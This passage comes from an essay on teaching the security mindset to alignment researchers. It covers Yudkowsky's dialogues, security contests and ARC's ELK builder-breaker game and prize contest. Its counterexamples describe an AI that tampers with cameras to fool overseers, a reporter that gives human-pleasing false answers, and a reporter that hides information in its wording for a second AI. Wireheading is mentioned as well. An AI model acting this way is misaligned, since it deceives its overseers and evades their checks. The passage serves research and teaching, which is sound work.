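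Yudkowsky also gives an AI example, from a conversation he had about measuring how fast an AI system improves itself, so that it wouldn't get far ahead of its developers overnight. The other person thought such fast progress unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. The developers should have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it. If that design works as intended, it is safe at any speed.

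Yudkowsky gives a different answer to which failure stories matter. He treats an improbable story as a sign that some assumption about the system is false, and therefore worth acting on even if nobody expects that exact story to happen. His approach works best when an easy design change removes the need for the assumption, as hashing does. It helps less when a researcher has twenty doubtful assumptions and only has time to fix three.

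### Learning from Amber's mistakes

When Amber asks how to train the skill, Coral can name established exercises only for ordinary paranoia. Some classes make students work out how to attack everyday systems. One professor gave a test asking for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. For the harder part, Coral improvises an exercise and warns that it probably won't work. She suggests that Amber write down the story of why a system is safe, check that it includes all the factual assumptions, and ask herself whether she really believes them.

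Amber starts with the assumption that the login system works to keep out attackers. Coral stops her and realises that her own advice left out the parts anyone would need to follow it. The assumptions have to be neutral facts that don't mention what anybody wants. Amber tries saying that the password is "too hard" to guess, then that it has "enough" entropy (a measure of unpredictability), then "sufficient" entropy. All of these words still refer to what she wants, and Amber gives up. Coral then gives the answer she was hoping for, which is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

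Someone can check those claims. Fifty bits correspond to about 10¹⁵ equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses have about a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular one. Coral then breaks the trillion down. The system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and they open fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these limits allow just under 800 billion guesses.

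But this breakdown assumes that the attacker guesses through the login system. Someone who has stolen the file of hashes, which is the theft Coral was worried about, can test guesses on their own computers as fast as the hardware allows. A former security consultant raised the danger of such offline guessing in the comments. So even Coral's model answer is incomplete, and a reader can see that because she gave specific numbers and conditions instead of just saying that the password is too hard to guess. This is a good reason to use the exercise, whether or not it changes anyone's mindset.

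The scene also illustrates what Collins calls mismatched salience, because Coral states her rule about neutral language only after Amber has broken it. Elsewhere Coral tells Amber four times that a summary is almost right or not exactly right, and each time explains what is wrong. A reader who would have made the same mistake gets the correction too, which is an advantage of a dialogue over an ordinary essay, where the author gives only the finished view.

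Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so Amber can make only mistakes that he already expected. A real beginner would make others, and those would tell an expert more about what he had failed to explain. The reader's own attempt also goes uncorrected. A reader who finishes the dialogue can probably explain why seven keys are little better than two, and may spot the same error in a different system, but can't tell from the dialogue whether they would have thought of hashing. Coral compares herself to a mathematician explaining why one line of proof looks more promising than another, which a listener may follow completely without becoming a mathematician.

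Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know whether the exercise trains the deeper skill. Coral says she is "wildly guessing" that it might. The dialogue ends with the hope that it will help people who already have good ordinary paranoia and "some fairly mysterious innate talents".

### Mr. Topaz and his drones

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is more pessimistic. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people might trick the drones into giving out money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. She asks Coral to give him a few tips, but Coral thinks there is no point.

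Topaz is bright, but Coral thinks the security mindset is a separate talent from general intelligence and programming ability. If it weren't, she argues, the Internet would be far more secure. One commenter, who had recently taken a computer security class, gave a less mysterious explanation for insecure software. Attackers got into a company where the commenter had worked because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of a safe version. Anyone could have found every such mistake by searching the code for that function, but nobody did. Engineers are seldom promoted for preventing an attack, so bad security may result more from incentives than from a lack of talent.

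The same commenter pointed out that the exam marks in the class had one peak, whereas one might expect two if people either had the gift or lacked it. This is weak evidence against an innate gift, because two equally large groups with the same normal spread produce a single peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, if the standard deviation in each group were 10 marks, a gifted group averaging 75 and an ungifted group averaging 60 would together produce one peak. The class also covered a lot of technical detail about particular flaws, which a student could learn without any gift. The marks can't rule out a gift, but Yudkowsky offers no better data in favour of one.

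Coral also thinks Topaz's investors couldn't fix the problem by hiring someone better, because people who lack the mindset can't recognise who has it. She borrows this idea from the investor Paul Graham, who argued that most chief executives lack the taste to tell which designers are good. In her example, investors are impressed by websites that require a capital letter and a punctuation mark in every password. She considers the rule silly because it accepts "Password1!" but rejects a long string of ordinary words that is much harder to guess. Anyone choosing a mentor for newcomers to alignment has the same difficulty.

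A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* described a manager who seems to have learned to recognise security expertise he didn't start with, which Coral's argument would make unlikely. A medical equipment maker promoted him to run security, although he came from ordinary software development. He hired consultants, took training courses and attended hacker conferences. After some years he was fluent in hacker culture and could judge the consultants' work and hire capable people. In Collins's terms, he acquired collective tacit knowledge by spending time with people who had it. This is one anecdote from an anonymous commenter, and the manager may have had a talent for security all along.

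Coral also makes an argument about odds. She puts Topaz's chances at 1,000,000 to 1 against, and guesses that a few tactful tips could improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. Both round to 0.0%. The same improvement makes far more difference in the middle of the range, where it raises a 15% chance of success (odds of about 5.7 to 1 against) to 47%. If the odds keep improving by the same factor, a graph of the chance of success forms the S-shaped logistic curve of the title, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

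Yudkowsky made these numbers up to illustrate a point, and they are more encouraging for teachers than Coral suggests. Advice that multiplied a learner's chances by five would be remarkably good teaching. It isn't enough for Topaz because his chances start so low and the whole project depends on him. A field with many newcomers can give them all the same advice and rely on those whose chances were closer to even to begin with, though it would still need a way to identify them.

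### A list that nobody else wrote

In 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the question with a list of more than forty points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He said that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher. To count as his peer, someone would have had to write such a list unprompted, and he thought nobody had, even though he had put off writing his own for years. He said he did not understand the ability to notice these problems without being argued into it, thought it was probably related to the security mindset, and did not know how to train it into others.

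This test is weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky acknowledged that others might have known all of it but been unable to write it up. They may also have had more pressing work. One commenter claimed to have preliminary notes covering much of the same ground. Another objected that many of the points were speculation about a technology nobody has seen, and that some contradicted the commenter's own best guesses. A researcher who disagreed with Yudkowsky would never have written his list, however good they were at finding flaws.

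The test also requires people to produce a complete set of failure stories from nothing, which few teachers would demand of a beginner. This is much harder than reading ten stories and picking out the two that deserve work, and a field could gain a lot from people who can do only the latter. Yudkowsky's statement that he can't train the ability is more informative, because he had written two long dialogues about it and had good reason to want successors. But he doesn't describe a course he ran or students he followed, so he may not have tried the methods that would work.

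### Rewards for raising the alarm

Teaching people to look for flaws can also make them worse at judging which flaws are serious. The forum author lc has argued that security culture encourages this. Everyone later regards an expert's correct dismissal of a threat as obvious, while false alarms are forgotten within a few years. The safest way for experts to protect their reputations is therefore to list everything that could go wrong and take credit for the items that come true.

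The same incentive may be worse among alignment researchers, because nobody can yet test many of their failure stories. A newcomer who copies senior researchers in such a culture could become very good at producing failure stories without learning to abandon one.

In a comment under the dialogue about Topaz, someone who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy raised a related complaint, asking whether companies with lax security are really making a mistake. A bank may know that fraud is a small part of its yearly costs and decide that the stronger measures its security experts want would cost more than they save. On this view, treating every security hole as dangerous may suit the designer of a single program, but not someone who has to divide a budget. Another commenter replied that many small holes are a reason to doubt one's estimate of how large the losses could become. Neither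 commenter settles the matter for AI, where people disagree about whether the worst outcome is a tolerable loss or the end of humanity.

### A contest with an automatic referee

Requiring proof is one way to discourage false alarms. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three security contests held in 2015 with 116 teams in all. Teams first spent about two weeks writing a program to a specification. In the spring the program was a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system, and in the autumn it was a cash machine and the bank computer it talks to. For the next two weeks teams read each other's code and looked for flaws. The builders could then repair the flaws others had found.

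A team that claimed a flaw had to submit a test that demonstrated it, and software checked the test against a reference program. Each team could submit only a limited number of tests against any one program, and teams that found the same flaw had to share the points, so they had reason to choose carefully. In the spring contest, the software rejected 15,314 of the 24,796 tests submitted, about 62%, even though the contestants were mostly experienced programmers who had just finished a series of online security courses. Some of the rejected tests may have been clumsy attempts to show a real flaw.

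Ruef and colleagues also report that, when breaking programs, teams that had built a working program of their own found about 5.4 more security flaws than teams that hadn't, after allowing for team size and contest (p = 0.012). Teams found about 1.2 more flaws for each extra member. Specialised tools for analysing code made no significant difference, perhaps because most of the flaws came from bad design or misused cryptography. For example, one cash machine accepted a copy of an old message, so an attacker could make it withdraw money from an account twice.

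The evidence for the finding about builders is weak, though the finding is appealing for alignment because it suggests that people learn to find holes in a proposal by trying to write one that works. The researchers did not assign teams at random, and 93 of the 108 breaking teams had qualified as builders, which leaves only 15 to compare them with. As Ruef and colleagues acknowledge, most of those 15 had tried to build the program and failed, so they may have been weaker programmers. The whole statistical model explains only about 3% of the variation in how many flaws teams found. The advantage of builders was not statistically significant for the total breaking score, which also counts ordinary bugs.

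The contests also did not test whether the security courses had worked. Nobody measured the participants beforehand, and only six of the building teams came from outside the courses, too few for a useful comparison.

The programs that survived are relevant to the harder half of Yudkowsky's distinction. They relied heavily on well-tested cryptographic libraries that leave the programmer few choices to get wrong, so an attacker would have had to break the library itself. The programmers had reduced the number of assumptions that their security depended on, as Coral recommends, but they did it by using other people's work. Coral accepts that a smart ordinary paranoid can do tolerably well on a simple system by following standard practice. Alignment doesn't yet have a trusted library that newcomers can use. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has also interpreted the security mindset as a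 builder's way of arguing.

### Two hours of game theory

Measuring whether students have learned to think like an attacker requires a definition of that skill. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, complained that educators usually define adversarial thinking as the ability to think like a hacker, which is too simple to yield clear goals for a course. Hamman (2020) repeats the complaint in a set of slides and takes a better definition from the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory of intelligence. In the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, this definition has three parts, which are technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning, meaning the ability to anticipate what an opponent will do.

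According to the textbook, strategic reasoning is well understood and fairly easy to teach through game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Students can learn to plan against an opponent who is also planning by understanding a simple example. A defender can guard only one of two servers, one worth three units to a thief and the other worth one. A beginner always guards the valuable one, so the thief takes the other and gains one unit. If the defender instead chooses at random, guarding the valuable server three-quarters of the time and the other server the rest, the thief can expect only three-quarters of a unit from either.

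In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues tested students before and after only two hours of game theory teaching. The students became better at anticipating the strategic actions of others, and the improvement was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence from security education that teaching improves any part of the security mindset. The researchers also suggest that game theory may change how students see the whole subject by making them more aware of the human opponent, but the study did not show this.

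Anticipating an opponent is very close to what game theory teaches, so the improvement is less surprising than a gain in finding real flaws would have been. The improvement is also in the part of adversarial thinking that *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes as easy to acquire. Kohno's student at the car dealership used what Hamman calls an unconventional perspective, which game theory doesn't obviously train.

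The result applies to only some failure stories. An AI that fakes its camera footage chooses its actions with the raters' response in mind, and a student of game theory might well foresee that. But in the clean-record story no one needs to plan anything, because training does the selecting. Coral makes the same point about the Internet when she says that selection matters more than the adversary. Students who learned always to look for a scheming opponent might miss the clean-record story.

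*The security mindset*, a 2023 article by Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, describes the mindset as a way of thinking characteristic of some security professionals, who believe it gives them a particular advantage in their work. Some employers already say they want to hire people with the mindset, but the professionals' belief doesn't show that they find more flaws than their colleagues. Other security researchers argue that there is little evidence for a single attacker's attitude, and would rather teach several attitudes suited to different jobs in developing a system.

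None of this work tests whether the skill transfers to a new field. The contests stayed within programming, and the game theory experiment measured how well students anticipated other people's actions. Kohno's students came closest when they turned from computers to traffic lights and car dealerships, but nobody measured how well they did or compared them with students who hadn't taken the course. Yudkowsky applies the security mindset to alignment by analogy. The analogy is sensible because both fields deal with rare failures that something may be selecting for, but it doesn't show that someone trained in one will be good at the other.

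A direct test would take few resources. An instructor could give a randomly chosen half of a class several weeks of security reviews, then ask all the students to criticise alignment proposals whose flaws researchers have already demonstrated in experiments. Markers would have to deduct points for false alarms as well as award them for real flaws, because otherwise the trained students could score higher just by writing longer lists.

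## The builder-breaker game and ARC's prize contest

Alignment researchers play a pen-and-paper game similar to the contests in which programmers break each other's code. They have no software to check whether an attack has worked, so the players have to argue about it. Paul Christiano began by playing both sides himself. He thought of an alignment method, looked for a failure story, and then repaired or replaced the method. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, later named the two sides the builder and the breaker. In early 2022 it offered the public prizes for playing one of them.

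Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train an AI system, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. A counterexample is a described situation in which a proposal's assumptions hold and the outcome is still bad. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is one way the world could be. It covers how the AI works inside and how people label its training data.
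3. The builder says what the AI ought to learn in that test case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the AI could learn instead.
5. The builder can ask for more detail, and can argue that the test case contradicts itself or that training would produce the good result after all.

If the builder wins the argument in the last step, the breaker must find another counterexample to the same proposal. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new proposal, which may be a repaired version of the old one. The game can end with a proposal that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments. It can also end with a test case that defeats every method the players can think of. Christiano would count that as a kind of success, because it could show what makes alignment difficult. In his 2021 essay, he put the chance of finding a method he couldn't break at 25–50%.

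Players can leave most details vague. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of proposals at once, and the builder fills in details only if that proves hard. But either player should be able to say more when asked, just as a mathematician should be able to supply a skipped step in a proof. Christiano and colleagues report that they very rarely need to be fully precise before they feel they know who will win. Beginners don't yet have that sense and can't get it from the rules.

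### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is mostly a series of these rounds, all on one problem. ARC announced it in *ARC's first technical report* and recommended it there as the clearest way to understand how ARC's researchers work.

In the example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and more devices for stopping thieves than a person could operate well. As in Christiano's earlier camera story, the AI chooses its actions by searching for ones whose predicted videos people would like. Some of these actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call the part that predicts the videos the predictor.

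The predictor must contain information about the tampering in some form, or it couldn't predict the footage that follows. This information is its latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues want to extract it by adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, nobody has to understand how the tampering works, because a "no" is enough to reject the plan. The problem is how to train a reporter to be honest when no person can check the answer.

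A counterexample counts only if the AI gives an answer it knows is wrong to a question it understands, about something as concrete as whether the diamond is in the room. Borderline cases don't count. For example, the predictor might expect the camera to show a diamond because a convincing fake will be there. If its reporter says the diamond is safe, the case meets the standard. This standard makes the breaker's task much clearer than in Christiano's essay, where the bad outcome was "egregious misalignment" in general.

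### Three rounds

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault so clumsily that people can always tell what happened and label the right answers. The builder hopes that a reporter trained this way will keep answering honestly in harder cases.

As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. People are supposed to reason with one too, but with different variables. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people think about where the diamond is. The builder hopes for a reporter that works out the diamond's position from the predictor's variables and translates it into "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

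The breaker offers the human simulator, a reporter that takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people are always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If a person mislabels a case, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. Once a clever plan fools the people watching, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe when it isn't.

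The breaker wins by showing that nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing the human simulator, even without showing that training would produce it. The builder can't object that real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets, because under worst-case rules an unlikely test case still counts if it is possible. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be odd for a method to work on messy systems and fail on a simple one.

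In the second round, the builder wants training cases that fool people. A human operator runs the vault and tries to deceive the others, then labels the case, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that gives the observer's answer now gets a lower score.

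The breaker answers with a more diligent simulator, one that reasons as well as it can with human concepts and checks all hundred flaws. It catches every flaw the operator catches, except those the predictor misses, which the direct translator would miss too. So training again doesn't favor the direct translator. Later the AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulator doesn't report it.

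In the third round, the builder has AI assistants teach people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favour, that the assistants are honest and work well. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network, may find some knowledge with far less computation than it would take to explain it. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only a little more computation than training the unsafe AI. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter that simulates a very well-educated human would still miss the rest.

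Unlike the first two, the third counterexample depends on the limit on cost. One reader asked ARC whether it would consider the problem solved without that limit, and another wanted to see a method that failed only because it was too expensive. These are good questions for a learner because they identify the assumption that the breaker's win depends on. A reader could also copy the way the breaker responds in each round. Every time the builder adds training cases that the old simulator would get wrong, the breaker makes the simulator just clever enough to get them right, so someone who has followed three rounds has a fair chance of predicting the fourth.

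### The simulation that contained itself

In the next proposal, imitative generalization, developers search for changes to people's picture of the world instead of letting gradient descent search through models that nobody can read. They keep the change that people find plausible and that lets them predict the video best. If this works, people end up knowing what the AI knows and can say whether the diamond is there.

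Christiano replied to this method with a story about simulating the world atom by atom. In it, the best model of the world describes only atoms. The computer that stores the video is also made of atoms, so anyone using the model can read the next frame from the simulated computer. Adding a statement such as "this cluster of atoms is a diamond" wouldn't improve the predictions. It would only make the model longer, and the method treats longer models as less probable to begin with, so the search leaves the statement out. People can then predict the footage perfectly but still have no way to find out about the diamond.

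The story he first told was impossible, because the simulation would have to contain the computer running it. At this point, a beginner might have claimed the round as the builder or given up the story as the breaker.

Christiano instead asked whether the problem remained without the impossible part. It seemed to remain, because even if the model was merely alien to people, nothing would lead the search to include a translation into human terms. After thinking about this version for some time, he concluded that it could probably happen and went back to looking for a better method. He acknowledged that more detail might reveal another contradiction.

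Someone could turn this into advice to check, when a story contains a contradiction, whether the bad ending depends on the part that is wrong. This is useful but takes skill, because the breaker has to think of a version without the mistake and see that it ends the same way. The advice can also be abused, since a breaker who can repair every refuted story never loses. As a partial safeguard, when a story contradicts something Christiano believes about the world, he may add that belief to a list of assumptions that alignment methods can rely on, and then reject every other story that violates it.

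A later reviewer liked the essay because it makes clear which parts are technical, such as the examples, and which are judgement calls, such as whether a story is plausible enough or a method doomed enough. That helps a learner see where judgement is needed, but not how to make those judgements.

The repaired story reappears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where the best Bayes net throws away familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They say the version in which the net models atoms instead is a useful picture but not very likely. They worry far more about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognise the net's variables as concepts. A newcomer who remembers only the atoms could easily dismiss the whole problem just because that version is unlikely.

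### Prizes for playing the builder

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entrants had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so that a breaker would need a new one to defeat it, but they didn't have to solve the problem. The top prize was for a promising proposal that ARC hadn't thought of or that took a new idea to break. ARC could add counterexamples to the public list during the contest, and later entries had to survive those as well.

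Teaching was one of the contest's aims. The Alignment Research Center described the problem as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". It encouraged people to ask even basic questions in public and offered to comment on rough outlines sent by email if staff had time. The announcement also described a general strategy for the breaker, which is to imagine an AI that deliberately does whatever earns the best training score. The builder then has to show either that training wouldn't produce such an AI or that the method works anyway.

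The first round covered entries received before 14 January. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to 8 people. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

By the time the contest closed in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one entry in six won a prize, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. ARC's research has since changed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that in 2026 it centres on estimating how a model will behave from the numbers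 inside it instead of from samples of its behaviour.

### What beat the entries

ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. It didn't say how many entries each counterexample defeated. Most of the counterexamples work the same way. The breaker assumes that the honest reporter, or direct translator, is complicated and slow because the predictor's knowledge is vast and strange, while the human simulator is simple and fast. The builder adds a test that the honest reporter passes and the simulator fails. The breaker then makes a small patch to the simulator so that it passes. As long as the patched simulator is still simpler and faster than the honest reporter, training may favour it.

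Some entrants, for example, noticed that the human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera makes it look safe. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The patched simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose a story that fits the video. Its answers vary a great deal but have nothing to do with what happened.

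The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. Sixteen of the winners ARC listed had proposed a version of it, and the next most popular idea had six. A dishonest reporter can beat the simple version by encoding information in its choice of words, which the second AI learns to decode. If the builder strips out the wording, the reporter can encode the information in answers nobody can check, such as answers about the far side of the moon.

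Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should not change sharply when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might slide a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched diamond. The first attempt takes a second, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it move into place. The honest reporter gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator's answer switches from the diamond being gone in the ninth to it being safe in the tenth, which distinguishes it from the honest reporter.

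To defeat this elegant idea, ARC had to make a new assumption, that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter's answers would then jump as well, and the simulator could easily look smoother.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* itself supplied another counterexample, to a family of entries that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could look at. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and only afterwards decides whether to steal the diamond. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is decided. A reporter under pressure to look at as little as possible can stop looking after the rigging and answer that the diamond is safe.

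Several commenters during the contest proposed protecting the diamond better, with a sensor-lined plexiglass box or a chip that sends signed messages. ARC wasn't interested in a better vault, because the vault stands for any situation in which an AI understands more than its overseers. One group of readers was confused about whether the opponent was the robber or the AI. The concrete story made the game easy to learn, but it also led some newcomers to work on the wrong problem.

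### What the entrants learned

Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours in all on the contest. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had talked about AI safety at length, including with Christiano. Halfway through, he doubted that he would win anything, but wrote that he would at least be able to say what was hard about the problem, instead of having tried random ideas without understanding it. Cotra, who helped write *Eliciting latent knowledge* but didn't work at ARC, guessed that 20 hours with the finished text would have given her about an even chance of a $5,000 prize. A commenter with a long background in alignment needed about five hours to learn the material and one more to produce a proposal and a counterexample to it.

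A commenter who had worked at ARC treated the time someone takes to come up with a decent proposal as a sign of research ability. Someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment might be a good fit for the field if they managed it in about 30 hours, split equally between reading, clearing up confusions and inventing. For someone who had already thought about alignment a lot, the figure was 2 to 8 hours, and the commenter expected many existing researchers to need less than one hour. The commenter added that a slow or failed attempt doesn't show that someone lacks ability.

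This is a reasonable way to find promising people, but it provides little evidence about teaching. If a person produces a good proposal after 30 hours, they may have learned the skill from the game or already had it. The number of hours needed also depends on who the person knows, as both Karnofsky and Cotra had discussed alignment with Christiano for years. Entrants mostly played the builder. They could earn credit for a new counterexample, but the main test was whether they could get round ARC's list of counterexamples, and a person can be good at that without knowing which ones matter.

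The best evidence of learning comes from an entrant who later reviewed *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They had just moved to Berkeley and were new to the field. They said that most of the value came from seeing the method used, because having to explain why a training method might produce the human simulator taught them more than reading about alignment problems. They described weekend retreats about ELK and guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite possibly more than 500. A friend they invited to work on it stayed in Berkeley and later did safety research at the AI company Anthropic.

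The same reviewer reported that many people never understood how ELK fitted into a larger plan for alignment, and sympathised with the argument that the contest had made newcomers think too much alike. ARC found that some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its staff, but most explored approaches they had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The entrants may have learned to think as ARC does, or the long text they had all read, with its strategies and list of counterexamples, may just have steered them towards the same ideas.

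Entrants also learned from one another. David Dalrymple received $5,000 for an idea he had published before the contest. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of the idea without an earlier remark by Scott Viteri, and he suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money. Viteri then won $10,000 for his own proposal.

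ARC's staff made the final decisions, and ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls", standards that shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and no doubt plenty of mistakes. One of these calls concerned the entries about helping a second AI. ARC gave only an honourable mention to proposals that hidden wording could defeat, because it thought a reporter could essentially always hide information that way. It gave prizes to proposals that only the harder trick with uncheckable answers could defeat, because that trick needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world. ARC was judging how much each counterexample had to assume, which is close to judging how much weight a failure story deserves. Entrants could read these decisions after the contest, but they didn't practise making them.

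So a prize shows that an entrant satisfied ARC, but nobody can yet say how often ARC was right. In the programming contests a rejected test was simply wrong, whereas an ELK entrant who disagreed with a verdict could only argue. The results would still make good teaching material. A teacher could show newcomers the proposals without the counterexamples, ask them to break each one, and compare their attempts with ARC's. Repeating the exercise after a month of playing the game would also show whether the game had brought their judgement closer to ARC's.

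### A cooperative game

Abram Demski, who won a prize in the contest, reworked the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thinks it works better if the players cooperate. Both want a plan that avoids catastrophe, so the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan while the builder guards against discarding a good one. A helpful breaker therefore looks for a counterexample to a proposal's central idea that also rules out as many similar proposals as possible.

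Demski also drops the requirement to reason about the worst case. A builder can claim that a plan will probably work if they state the assumptions that make failure improbable. Suppose the plan depends on at least one coin landing heads, and the breaker points out that they might all land tails. With ten coins, this happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if the failure is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. The breaker can still reply that one improbable counterexample suggests many others like it, which together might be too likely to dismiss. In this version, players practise weighing failure stories, which ARC's version mostly leaves out.

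Demski describes an early and a late game. In the early game, plans and objections are both informal, and a breaker who thinks the whole idea is doomed should say why. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes that as a good sign, because it suggests the plan is plausible enough to need more detail. The kind of objection therefore gives learners a rough measure of progress that doesn't depend on knowing who is right. Demski thinks technical objections are useful even when the breaker has only a vague feeling that the plan is doomed.

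Demski also warns against reading a breaker's move as a forecast. Alignment researchers often ask whether an AI might "wirehead", or seize control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. They mean that rewards alone can't rule this out, since an AI that wants the reward and one that wants to do the task may behave the same in training. A newcomer could mistake the question for a prediction. But if somebody proposed a safety plan that relied on AIs wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

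As an exercise, he suggests playing the game on the whole of alignment until the player has a vague but plausible plan, then noting which terms need a better definition before anyone could judge the plan. A workshop exercise called the Alignment Game Tree turns the same moves into a group activity.

### Does the game rule out too much?

In the comments under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a researcher posting as TurnTrout objected that the game leads players astray. The breaker raises a speculative danger, the builder designs around it, and the breaker raises another. After several rounds, they are exploring only a small set of contorted solutions and may have abandoned a simple method that would have worked.

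TurnTrout's example was an AI that learns by imitation before developers reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that it might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamonds. TurnTrout conjectured that the first few rewards would strengthen whatever the network already uses to recognise diamonds, leaving little chance for a motive based on the training process to develop. He accepted that he might be wrong. But he often saw people conclude from such a counterexample that basic reinforcement learning was hopeless, when they could have asked under what conditions the AI would learn to care about diamonds or about reward. Researchers could partly answer that question by finding the concepts that today's models rely on and watching how training changes them in experiments.

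Demski replied that the builder can make these arguments within the game, and that when a plan depends on something testable, the builder's next move can be to test it. He compared the game to searching a tree of options, in which a counterexample lowers the estimate for a branch without closing it. He thought that players who treat counterexamples as final and never return to earlier ideas are playing badly, and he saw no reason the game should make them do so. TurnTrout largely accepted this, saying that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it.

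Demski's answer works for his own version of the game but less well for ARC's, where a single possible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal and the builder can't answer that it is unlikely. One reader of the contest rules asked whether a counterexample would still count if its probability shrank exponentially with the size of the network. The entrant who reviewed *Eliciting latent knowledge* also found it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. ARC's reason for the rule is that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, too quickly for anyone to find another. That may be a good policy for a small research group that knows what it is leaving out. Christiano thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter. But a newcomer who learns alignment through ARC's game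 will get a lot of practice at rejecting proposals and little at deciding that a possible failure is too unlikely to worry about.

Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he didn't see how to apply current observations to far more capable systems with much confidence. He compared doing so to guessing the landscape beyond the next hill by studying this side of it. He also suspected that a large enough network would contain the beginnings of the bad motive from the start, so training would have to select against it. TurnTrout thought that training would strengthen simpler things first, much as image networks learn to detect edges early. Demski said this point could change his mind. If someone had a measure of simplicity and good reason to believe it ruled out networks that model their own training, he would consider the worry about deceptive AI basically solved, but as far as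 he knew, nobody had made that argument successfully.

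## Problem sets and workshop exercises in alignment

ARC's contest set newcomers one large problem. In the same year, three alignment researchers wrote collections of smaller ones. Richard Ngo published a list of a few dozen exercises. Vivek Hebbar wrote a set for people applying to work with him and Nate Soares of MIRI. John Wentworth ran six weeks of workshops for newcomers in the mentorship programme MATS. People can do many of these exercises alone or in pairs, without taking up an expert's time, but they then need another way to find out whether their answers are good.

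### A list with stars and a few answers

Ngo thought people who wanted to think better about alignment struggled to know where to start. His exercises were for readers who had taken an introductory course, and he rated the difficulty of each from one to three stars. He warned that the ratings might be badly off because he hadn't tried to solve all the exercises. Some cover standard knowledge in machine learning. Others are open research questions, and one of the three-star exercises is to write a proposal for ARC's contest.

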